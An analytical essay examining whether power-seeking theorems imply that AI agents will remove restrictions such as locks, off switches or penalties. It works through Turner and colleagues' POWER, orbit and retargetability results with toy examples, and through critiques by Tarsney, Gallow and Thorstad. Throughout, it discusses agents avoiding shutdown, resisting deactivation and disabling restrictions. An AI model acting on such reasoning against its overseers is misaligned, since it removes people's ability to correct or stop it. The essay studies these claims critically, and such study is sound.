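# Do power-seeking theorems show that agents will remove the restrictions placed on them?

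## The question and the concepts it needs

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about the best actions for an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, when that goal is unspecified. According to these results, in certain environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is best for most of the goals the agent might have. One might infer that most agents have a reason to remove a restriction if they can, because options are useful for most goals and a restriction takes options away.

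A restriction is anything that someone outside the agent imposes to narrow what it does, such as a blocked action, an off switch, a penalty, or an instruction. An agent removes a restriction when it acts to make the restriction stop working. These definitions are broad because the inference, if sound, would apply to almost any means people have of controlling an AI system. But the theorems compare sets of options, while removal is a particular act that takes time and can fail or provoke a response. Some restrictions, such as instructions, also don't take away any of the agent's options.

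### From an informal argument to a theorem

The informal argument predates the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", including protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that if changing its own code serves a system's goals, the system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

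Bostrom lists five such intermediate aims: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Removing restrictions is not among them, so one has to derive it by reasoning that if surviving is useful to an agent, so is disabling its off switch. Bostrom gave a reason for caution about such derivations when he wrote that we can predict that an agent will pursue an intermediate aim, but not which specific actions it will take to achieve it. For example, an agent that needs to stay on could disable the switch, or it could avoid giving anyone a reason to press it.

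In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) aimed to replace this kind of reasoning with proof. Some researchers had suspected that the worry came from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues answered that the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the agent's environment, and that these symmetries arise in many environments where the agent can be shut down. The closing discussion of the final version (2021) also covers what this means for restrictions. It considers a real-world agent that maximises its average reward and whose designers plan to deactivate it if it misbehaves. The plan might not work, because such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

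That sentence does not follow directly from the theorem. The theorem is about avoiding one state, shutdown, by choosing among actions already in the model. Stopping people from deactivating the agent is an action against a restriction, and "if physically possible" assumes that the agent has such an action available. Whether it does depends on the environment, not on the agent's goal. The phrase also leaves open what the agent would give up by taking the action.

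### Five rooms and a lock

A small example illustrates the theorems' vocabulary. A delivery robot stands in a hall with five rooms. Rooms A and B are open, and rooms C, D and E are behind a locked door. The robot can enter A or B immediately, or it can unlock the door and then enter any of the five. Once it enters a room, it stays there permanently. The lock is the restriction, and the robot removes it by unlocking the door.

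| State | Actions available |
|---|---|
| Hall, door locked (start) | enter A; enter B; unlock the door |
| Hall, door unlocked | enter A, B, C, D or E |
| Room A, B, C, D or E | stay |

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. The example has seven states, and every probability is 1. If the lock jammed one time in ten, unlocking would lead to the unlocked hall with probability 0.9 and leave the robot where it was with probability 0.1. The theorems allow for random outcomes like this.

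The rooms are end states, which are states where the agent can stay forever. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as an end state that the agent cannot leave, such as the "game over" screen in their Pac-Man example. Here the robot cannot leave any of the five rooms, which simplifies the arithmetic, and any one of them could represent shutdown.

A policy is a rule that picks one action for each state. The robot has three choices in the locked hall and five in the unlocked one, so it has fifteen policies. Many of them produce the same behavior, because a robot that goes straight to A never uses its rule for the unlocked hall. From the start, the robot can take only seven different routes: directly to A, directly to B, or through the unlocked hall to one of the five rooms.

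So far the robot has no goal. A reward function supplies one by assigning a number to each state, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Suppose that both hall states carry 0 and the rooms carry these rewards: A 6, B 2, C 10, D 0, E 4. The agent maximises the total over time, and the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, fixes how much a reward one step later counts. Starting from state s₀, the total is

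R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Walking straight into A gives nothing at first and then 6 at every later step, for a total of 6γ/(1 − γ). Unlocking the door and going on to C delays the reward by one more step and gives a total of 10γ²/(1 − γ). An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this total, so unlocking is optimal when γ is above 0.6, because 10γ is then greater than 6. Two robots that value the rooms identically can therefore differ in whether they unlock the door. A patient robot with γ = 0.9 gets 81 by unlocking it and 54 by going to A. An impatient robot with γ = 0.5 would get 5 by unlocking it and 6 by going to A, so it leaves the door locked.

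Some of the results, including the one behind the sentence on deactivation, concern perfectly patient agents, which maximise the average reward per step in the long run. Turner and colleagues call their policies average-optimal. Only the room where such an agent ends up matters, because a finite number of steps in the hall does not change its long-run average. With the rewards above, the robot must unlock the door, because C gives 10 and nothing outside the door gives more than 6. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, the robot no longer needs to unlock the door. It can go directly to A or unlock the door first, and both routes give the same average reward as long as it ends up in A.

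The model already restricts what a goal can be. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that these theorems assume an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a sum of rewards collected step by step. He adds that they also assume a good deal about the situations the agent faces. He regards both as limits on how far the theorems can support a claim about goals and situations in general.

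### Three claims about removal

Saying that an agent "has an incentive" to remove a restriction can mean three things. The usefulness claim is that the agent would be better off without the restriction. The majority claim is that removing the restriction is the best action for most possible goals. The prediction claim is that a given trained system will try to remove it. Each claim after the first needs evidence that the previous one does not provide.

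The usefulness claim is the easiest to defend. Tarsney's version of the argument starts from the set of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If removing a restriction leaves every earlier option available, the larger set is no worse for any goal, because the agent can still choose whatever it would have chosen before. Survival looks useful for almost any goal for the same reason, on the simplifying assumption that a living agent can always do nothing and so get whatever a dead one gets. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that having more options is not always an advantage, since it takes more deliberation and can cause resentment among those with fewer. This objection is fair for people and real machines, but it doesn't apply to the ideal agent of the theorems, which deliberates without spending time or effort.

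An agent might be better off without a restriction even when it would be irrational to remove it. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, if the door had never had a lock, the impatient robot could go directly to C and collect a total of 10. With the lock in place, it does best by choosing room A, for a total of 6, because unlocking the door first would bring only 5.

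The majority claim takes such drawbacks into account, because it is about which action is best overall. But "most" is hard to define here. Gallow proves that whenever two actions in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Likewise, infinitely many reward functions make it best for the robot to unlock the door, and infinitely many make it best to walk into A. Counting them therefore can't show which action most goals favour. A claim about most goals needs a rule for comparing the two collections, and different rules can give different answers.

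Tarsney draws the agent's goal at random, treating all outcomes alike, ruling out no goal in advance, and ignoring agents that are indifferent to everything. Convergence on an option is weak if the random agent is at least as likely to take it as the alternative, strict if the agent is more likely to take it, and absolute if the agent takes it with probability 1. His agents care only about the final outcome, so using a step to unlock a door does not make them worse off. Given a choice between unlocking the door and leaving it locked, convergence on unlocking is strict but not absolute, because an agent whose favourite room is C, D or E will unlock it, while one that likes A or B best gains nothing by doing so.

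That result requires the larger set of options to include every option in the smaller one. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely look like this, since most actions close off something that another action would have left open. Suppose that unlocking the door set off an alarm that sealed room A. The robot would then choose between having A and B available and having B, C, D and E available, and neither set contains the other. Turner and colleagues can still compare such sets in some cases, because their theorems allow the states to be relabeled first and count reward functions by reshuffling which state gets which reward.

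Facts about possible goals are not enough to establish the prediction claim. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's own formulation moves from what would help an agent achieve its goals to what agents are likely to do. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. A defender of the theorems could reply that in an MDP the reward function represents everything the agent wants, including its scruples, so an agent that will not rob the bank has a reward function on which robbery is not optimal. That is correct, but the prediction then depends on how many of the systems people build have such reward functions, which a count over all possible reward functions does not show.

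The power-seeking theorems address the majority claim. Turner and colleagues grant that some goals are likelier than others, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Later work partly addresses both limitations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considered only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training. These results still describe what holds across a class of goals or decision procedures. Predicting that a particular system will try to remove its restrictions also requires knowing something about the goals its training has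 given it.

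## How the power-seeking theorems work

Infinitely many reward functions favour one action and infinitely many favour another, so Turner and colleagues compare them by sorting reward functions into finite groups and counting within each group. They first have to define what an agent's options are and when one set of options is larger than another.

### Options and POWER

An agent's total reward depends only on which states it visits and when. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its state visit distribution, a list with one entry for each state. Each entry is the expected number of steps the agent spends in that state, with a step t moves from now counted as γᵗ instead of 1. In the five-room example, a robot that walks directly into A has entries of 1 for the locked hall and γ/(1 − γ) for room A. A robot that unlocks the door and goes on to C has 1 for the locked hall, γ for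 the unlocked hall and γ²/(1 − γ) for room C. The agent maximises the total found by multiplying each entry by its state's reward and adding the results.

The options at a state are the visit distributions available from it. The locked hall has seven (one for each route), the unlocked hall has five, and each room has one. Some options can never be the single best choice. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them forever never beats settling in the better one. An option is non-dominated if some reward function and some discount rate make it strictly better than every other option at that state. Only non-dominated options matter for the theorems.

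The best total an agent can get from a state s, written V\*(s, γ), shows how well it can pursue one particular goal from there. Averaging over many goals gives a measure of how well it can pursue goals in general, and Turner and colleagues build their definition of power on this average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average is taken over a probability distribution of reward functions R, and the user of the formula has to choose that distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the sum, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an amount per step.

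Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In an end state the agent collects the same reward R forever, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The POWER of an end state is therefore the average of R, which is 1/2.

Now take a state from which the agent can move in one step to either of two end states, with rewards R₁ and R₂. The agent will choose the better one, so the same cancellation leaves the average of the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers are below x is x², so the larger one has density 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. With k end states one step away, the same calculation gives k/(k + 1), so the unlocked hall has a POWER of 5/6.

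POWER depends on how often the agent can be in each state it can reach, not only on how many such states there are. Turner and colleagues also consider a state where the agent can either stay or visit a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. The neighbouring state adds less to POWER than one where the agent could stay, because the agent can be there only every other step. For a perfectly patient agent, the POWER is 7/12, compared with 2/3 if it could stay in either state.

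One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, unlocking the door seeks more POWER than entering A, because 5/6 is more than 1/2. But the comparison depends on the choice of uniform rewards. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 to room A and 0 to everything else, no state has more POWER than room A. A distribution can favor any other end state in the same way, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore need a result that holds across many distributions, so that they can claim shutdown has little POWER without choosing a distribution to suit the claim.

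### Orbits and "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its numbers among the states in every possible way. Each reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. In an environment with finitely many states, every orbit is finite, so we can count the reward functions in an orbit even though there are infinitely many overall.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts kill the player. If Pac-Man goes left, he dies immediately. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and the six resulting utility functions form an orbit.

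| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | How this row arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | starting point |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | swap death and cherry in the starting point |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | swap death and apple in the starting point |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | swap cherry and apple in the starting point |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | then swap death and cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | or instead swap death and apple |

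Survival is best in four of the six rows. Each row where death is best yields two where survival is best, because death's number can be swapped with either fruit's. Any three different numbers would give the same split as 10, 5 and 0.

In the theorems, going right is better than going left for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, right is strictly better for at least as many reward functions as left is. So right is at least as good as left for at least half of every orbit. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" because an even split qualifies, but stricter in that every orbit must meet the condition. Each reward function in an orbit counts equally, however likely anyone is to specify it.

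The theorems apply the same idea to probability distributions over reward functions, by reshuffling which state gets which reward throughout the distribution. A single known reward function is the special case where the distribution puts all its weight on that function. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, reshuffling leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so a claim that holds for most distributions in the orbit holds for that one.

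### The copy condition

Pac-Man has two ways to survive and one way to die, so the set of ways to survive is clearly larger. In more complex environments, each option is a sequence of visits to states, and Turner and colleagues compare sets of these sequences by relabeling the states.

Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction. The left path leads to a lobby with rooms A and B, the right path leads to a lobby with rooms C, D and E, and the robot can't turn back. If we swap the labels of the two lobbies, of A and C, and of B and D, the two options on the left become two of the three options on the right. In this sense, the right side contains a copy of the left side, even though the rooms are different.

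The relabeling must either swap each state with one other state or leave it in place, so that applying the relabeling twice restores the original labels. It must also reproduce the visit distributions exactly at every discount rate. A route on the right would not count as a copy if it took one step longer or reached its room with a slightly different probability.

The central step of the proofs is a matching argument. Take any reward function that makes left strictly better than right, and swap its rewards in the same pairs: the rewards of the two lobbies, of A and C, and of B and D. The copied routes on the right now earn exactly what the routes on the left earned before, so the best route on the right earns at least as much as the old best on the left. The routes on the left now earn what the copied routes on the right earned before, which was at most the old best on the right. Putting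 these together gives

new right ≥ old left > old right ≥ new left,

so the swapped reward function makes right strictly better.

For instance, suppose the reward is 0 in the lobbies, 10 in room A, 1 in B, 6 in C, 3 in D and 8 in E. The robot should go left, since A is the best room. After the swap, the reward is 6 in A, 3 in B, 10 in C, 1 in D and 8 in E, so the robot should go right.

The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because swapping again recovers each original. Within an orbit, every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so those favouring left cannot outnumber those favouring right. But some reward functions that favour right have no partner that favours left, because when room E has the highest reward, the robot may do best by going right both before and after the swap.

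Turner and colleagues turn this argument into two results that hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, s and s′. If the options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions (those that keep rewards within fixed limits). If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most bounded distributions.

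For the reverse claim to be false, only one orbit needs to contain more distributions that give s more POWER than distributions that give it less. The proof also shows that s has strictly more POWER whenever every state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. The proposition compares only two states at a time. The distributions that rank a first state above a second may not be the ones that rank the second above a third, so the pairwise comparisons don't imply that most distributions agree with the whole ranking.

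Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. It requires the options that begin with a to contain a copy of the options that begin with a′, and its two conclusions each need a further condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions.
- If the only way to get from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ is to take one of those two actions, or an action with identical effects, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions.

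Again, if a offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse claims are false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The junction meets all of these conditions, so going right gives the robot more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3 for going left, with uniform rewards) and is optimal for most reward functions. The extra conditions rule out cases where the matching would fail. If the robot could return to the junction from the left lobby, going left would keep the rooms on the right available too. If a third corridor led more quickly to room C, moving the highest reward from A to C could make that corridor the best choice instead of the path on the right.

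These propositions give the clearest support for the idea that agents keep their options open. Turner and colleagues suggest, for example, that a robot crossing a room with a vase tends not to break it immediately, since breaking it would close off every future in which the vase is intact. But they describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy, because two sets of options rarely match step for step.

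### Where very patient agents end up

The matching becomes easier for perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward per step. For these agents, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which list the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that settles in room C spends all its time there, and one that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. The steps in the hall no longer count, so the matching doesn't require two routes to take equally long.

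Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of such long-run patterns, X and Y, that the agent can bring about from its starting state. It requires that X contain a copy of Y, and that no pattern in X or Y share a state with any pattern outside both sets that could be the single best one for some reward function. Under these conditions, for most distributions over reward functions, an agent maximising average reward is at least as likely to find an optimal pattern in X as in Y. If X also contains a pattern that lies outside the copy and could be the single best one, the same claim with X and Y swapped is false.

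The robot's locked hall satisfies these conditions if X is settling in C, D or E and Y is settling in A or B. The reward function used earlier (A 6, B 2, C 10, D 0, E 4, and 0 for both hall states) has 840 rearrangements over the seven states. Each room is the best in 168 of them, so the best room is behind the door in 504 and in front of it in 336. The theorem guarantees only that the best room is behind the door in at least as many rearrangements as it is in front.

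Copies are harder to find when outcomes depend on chance. If one route leads to C nine times out of ten and to D otherwise, its long-run pattern is a mixture of the two rooms, and a copy must have the same proportions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the theorem's condition hard to meet, and hope for a version that also covers sets that are almost similar.

The shutdown-avoidance result is a special case, Corollary 6.14. Suppose the agent can reach at least two different states from its starting state and stay in either one forever. Then, for any one of these states and for most distributions, at least one of the agent's other long-run patterns is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in that state. If there is a third state in which the agent can stay forever, the reverse claim is false.

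The corollary applies to any state where an agent can stay put, and by itself it doesn't imply that the agent avoids entering that state. A robot, for example, can pause in the middle of a room and then move on. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it. To end up anywhere else, the agent must never enter shutdown, so an agent that tends to end up elsewhere also tends to avoid shutdown. In the full Pac-Man game, going left into the ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, whereas the other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual score.

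Theorem 6.13 has the same limitation as the corollary in its general form. It concerns where a very patient agent ends up, not which action it takes first. A robot that will settle in room A, for example, may still unlock the door on the way. To draw conclusions about actions, Turner and colleagues add an assumption they call a fork in the road. Two actions must lead to sets of long-run patterns that have nothing in common, and one set must contain a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set is then average-optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as the other action, and it also tends to seek more POWER. They expect such forks to be common where actions are irreversible. Dying in Pac-Man is an example, since nothing the player can reach after dying can also be reached by surviving.

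### When seeking POWER is a detour

If the two actions lead to overlapping sets, the one that gives the agent more POWER may be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner at first took the results to show more than they do, and corrected this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* after Rohin Shah, a co-author on the final paper, and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem. In the post's example, which Shah suggested, you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third career. After trade school you can still go to college.

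Trade school gives you more POWER than college because all three careers are available from trade school and only two are available from college. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, trade school's POWER is 3/4 and college's is 2/3. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, each career is the best one a third of the time, so two-thirds of the time you should go directly to college, because trade school would only delay you. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same numbers to prove that an action can seek more POWER for most reward distributions without being optimal for most of them.

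The two measures differ because POWER is an average of how much the agent can get, while the theorems about actions concern how often an action is best. Trade school helps a good deal in the third of cases where the trade is the best career. In the other cases it only causes a short delay, which hardly affects a patient agent's average but is enough to make the direct route better. POWER also measures what the agent can get once it is in a state, so it doesn't include what the agent gives up to get there.

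Proposition 6.9 does not apply to this choice because the routes from trade school to the first two careers pass through an extra state, so they are not copies of the direct routes. Theorem 6.13 applies, but only to the three careers as destinations. According to the post, the example rules out any theorem on which an agent always seeks out the future states with the most power. The best choice also depends on where the agent starts. This matters for restrictions because removing one is often an extra step toward something the agent wants, and having more options after that step is not enough to show that the step is worth taking.

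### Decision procedures that do not optimise

So far the agent has always chosen the best option, but the matching argument requires only that the agent's choice changes with the rewards when someone swaps them. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property retargetable. Their paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows that retargetability is enough to produce the same kind of majority.

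Their definition starts from a procedure that takes some parameter θ, such as a utility function, and chooses among outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if, within each orbit, one can find n reshufflings that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever θ makes the procedure likelier to choose from A than from B, each of the n reshufflings of θ makes it likelier to choose from B.
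2. Each reshuffled parameter is one that the procedure is allowed to have.
3. Different reshufflings never turn parameters that favour A into the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that if these conditions hold, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. To prove this, each of the n reshufflings is applied to the set of an orbit's parameters that favour A, which produces n groups, each as large as the original set. The first two conditions ensure that every member of these groups favours B and belongs to the same orbit, and the third ensures that the groups don't overlap. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit makes B at least as likely as A.

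In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because death can trade places with the cherry or the apple, so the theorem gives the two-to-one ratio in the table. The third condition is easy to overlook, but the ratio can fail without it. An appendix describes an artificial procedure in which three of the six parameters favour death, and swapping death with either fruit always changes the choice to survival. Each of the other three parameters results from two different swaps, so the six swaps produce only three parameters that favour survival, and the orbit splits three to three.

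The theorem shows that more copies guarantee a larger majority, a question Turner and colleagues had left open. If a perfectly patient agent must settle in one of 100 end states, one of which is shutdown, shutdown can trade places with each of the other 99. At least 99 of every 100 reward functions in an orbit therefore make some other end state at least as good as shutdown. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the result as showing that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. The dissertation's abstract also concludes that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This is a claim about probability, but the theorem gives a share of an orbit, which is a probability only if all the orbit's members are equally likely.

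The theorems don't require agents to be optimal, because many other ways of choosing also respond to swapped utilities. The table below gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under four of the procedures that Turner and Tadepalli consider. The maximiser takes the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimiser takes the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with utility of at least 3.

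| Utilities of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | above 0.999 | 1 |

For the first three procedures, survival is more likely than death in four rows and less likely in two. The minimiser survives in most rows even though it does as badly as possible by its own utility function, so survival is more common because more of the outcomes involve it, not because staying alive benefits the agent. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive, but in four of the six rows the two are equally likely. The theorem still applies because ties count for neither side, though its conclusion is much weaker for the satisficer than the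 phrase "tends to survive" suggests.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If B contains n copies of A, and the relabelings that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged, then in every orbit the utility functions that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1. The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. In one of their examples, the procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice to survival, so the ratio is five to one.

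Their counterexample is a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its parameter. Reshuffling the parameter never changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply. A procedure doesn't have to respond to its parameter for the theorem to apply, though. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also ignores its parameter, but it survives two times out of three on every input. The first condition concerns only parameters that favour death, and the random procedure meets it because it has no such parameters.

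The result also depends on what the procedure is retargetable over. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a situation in which the player dies unless it goes down. A procedure that assigns a value to each action and takes the highest-valued one is retargetable from "down" to the other four. By the theorem, at least four times as many of its parameter settings make it choose one of those actions as make it choose down, so it usually dies. A procedure that assigns values to where the player ends up is retargetable from dying to the many outcomes that require survival, so it usually goes down.

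## From keeping options open to removing a restriction

The theorems compare actions by the options available after each one. To apply them to a restriction, we need a model in which removing it is one of the agent's actions. The delivery robot example is one, but unlocking the door both opened three rooms and used up a step. To see the effect of the extra options alone, suppose that the agent loses nothing by removing the restriction.

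### Two versions of every state

The robot now starts outside the hall and makes a single, final choice to keep the lock or remove it. Either way, it is in the hall one step later. What it can do there depends on its choice, so "in the hall" must become two states, one with the lock on and one with the lock off. The rooms are split in the same way.

| State | Actions available |
|---|---|
| Start | keep the lock; remove the lock |
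| Hall, lock on | enter A or B |
| Hall, lock off | enter A, B, C, D or E |
| Any room, lock on or off | stay |

The robot can reach ten states: the start, two halls, two rooms with the lock on and five with the lock off. If we swap the labels "on" and "off" everywhere, the two routes available after keeping the lock become two of the five available after removing it, with the same timing. The options after removal therefore contain a copy of the options after keeping the lock.

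The other conditions of Proposition 6.9 also hold. The robot never returns to the start, where it has only two actions. Removing the lock also lets it reach room C, which lies outside the copy and is the single best destination for some reward functions. So for most reward functions, removing the lock is at least as good as keeping it, and the reverse claim is false at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. Removing the lock also gives the robot more POWER, 5/6 compared with 2/3 under uniform rewards.

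The derivation works for any blocked set of states in a finite environment. Suppose that when the restriction is on, every action that might lead into the blocked set has the same effect as some permitted action, and when it is off, every action has its normal effect. The agent can then do anything without the restriction that it can do under it, by choosing the permitted actions directly, and each step has the same probabilities. Swapping "on" and "off" therefore turns every visit distribution available under the restriction into one available without it, at every discount rate. The copy condition is hard to meet elsewhere but easy to meet here, because the copy of each state is the same state without the restriction.

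However, the copy condition fails if a blocked action does something the robot could not otherwise do. Suppose the robot can stand still in the hall only by pushing against the locked door. Removing the lock then takes away its option to wait, so a robot whose reward is highest in the hall would rather keep the lock.

### Goals that depend on the lock

Proposition 6.9 guarantees only that removal is at least as good for half of every orbit. In this example, if the ten states all have different rewards, there are 3,628,800 ways to arrange them. When γ is close enough to 1, only the state where the robot ends up matters. It can end up in seven states: A and B with the lock on, and all five rooms with it off. Each of the seven has the highest reward equally often, so removal is best in 2,592,000 arrangements (5/7, or about 71 percent) and keeping the lock is best in the rest. For a perfectly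 patient robot, Turner and Tadepalli's result on multiple copies guarantees a majority of at least two to one, or about 67 percent.

The result depends on how patient the robot is. As γ approaches 0, the robot considers only which version of the hall has the higher reward, so the reward functions in the orbit split evenly between the two.

In two-sevenths of these arrangements, the robot most wants to be in A or B with the lock on, so it keeps the lock. In another two-sevenths, it most wants to be in A or B with the lock off, so it removes the lock only because it prefers the room without one. In the remaining three-sevenths, it most wants to be in C, D or E, and it must remove the lock to get there. The first two groups are the same size, so the surplus in favour of removal comes entirely from the three extra rooms. The figure of 71 percent therefore overstates how often the lock is an obstacle,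 because in two out of every five cases of removal the robot goes to a room that was already open.

### Goals that ignore the lock

A robot that delivers parcels probably has no preference about the lock itself. Suppose, then, that each state has the same reward whether the lock is on or off. If the robot keeps the lock, it can end up in the better of A and B. If it removes the lock, it can end up in the best of all five rooms and gets there just as soon. The difference in total reward is

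γ²/(1 − γ) × [max(A, B, C, D, E) − max(A, B)],

where each letter stands for that room's reward. The maximum over a larger set is never smaller, so this difference is never negative.

If the five rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each room has a 1/5 chance of being the best. Removing the restriction then makes the robot better off with probability 3/5 and makes no difference with probability 2/5. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average gain is 1/6 per step once the robot is in its room.

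We don't need a power-seeking theorem for this result. Counting over orbits is a poor fit for goals that don't depend on the lock, because most reshufflings of the ten states produce a reward function that does. For example, if we exchange the rewards for "A with the lock on" and "C with the lock off", the robot values room A differently depending on the lock. So we can't infer from a majority of the whole orbit whether keeping or removing the lock is better under the reward functions that don't depend on it. The matching argument behind the theorems still works, but trivially. Swapping "on" and "off" leaves a reward function that doesn't depend on the lock unchanged, so if keeping the lock were strictly better than removing it, removing it would also have to be strictly better than keeping it, which is impossible.

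Tarsney's argument that a larger set of options is no worse for any goal has the same form but is more general. It implies that removing a restriction is at least as good as keeping it in any finite sequence of choices and chance events, however patient the agent is and whether or not its utility is a sum of rewards. The argument requires the agent to maximise expected utility, which Tarsney treats as a substantive assumption. He is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so.

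But "at least as good" is a weak conclusion, because an agent that gains nothing by removing a restriction has no reason to remove it. The share of goals for which removal is strictly better depends on how much the restriction blocks.

| Open rooms | Locked rooms | Goals may depend on the lock: removal is best | Goals ignore the lock: removal brings a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100/101 (99%) | 99/100 (99%) |
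| 2 | 3 | 5/7 (71%) | 3/5 (60%) |
| 99 | 1 | 100/199 (50.3%) | 1/100 (1%) |

When one room out of a hundred is locked, most reward functions still favour removal in the theorems' sense. But among goals that don't depend on the lock itself, only one in a hundred gives the robot anything to gain from removing it. A narrow ban on one kind of action looks more like the bottom row than the top one. However, people tend to restrict what they expect an agent to want. If someone locked room C because the robot kept trying to get in, the robot may well try to remove the lock, even though few possible goals favour room C.

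### The same argument for resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already applied this kind of reasoning to resources. Its model divides the universe into regions, and the agent chooses an action for each region at every step. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allocates to it, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions, and it picks the best strategy that its resources allow.

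This model can represent a restriction as a resource the agent lacks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing space travel, for example, by having the agent's actions do nothing in some regions until it obtains and spends certain resources. A locked door would work the same way, with its key as the resource.

Their theorems are about whether an agent will exploit a region whose state makes no difference to its utility. They call a plan in such a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and gives back whatever it used.

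- Theorem 1: if an optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused to carry out a cheap lunch, some optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 2: if the resources from a cheap lunch make possible a strategy that beats anything the agent could do without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
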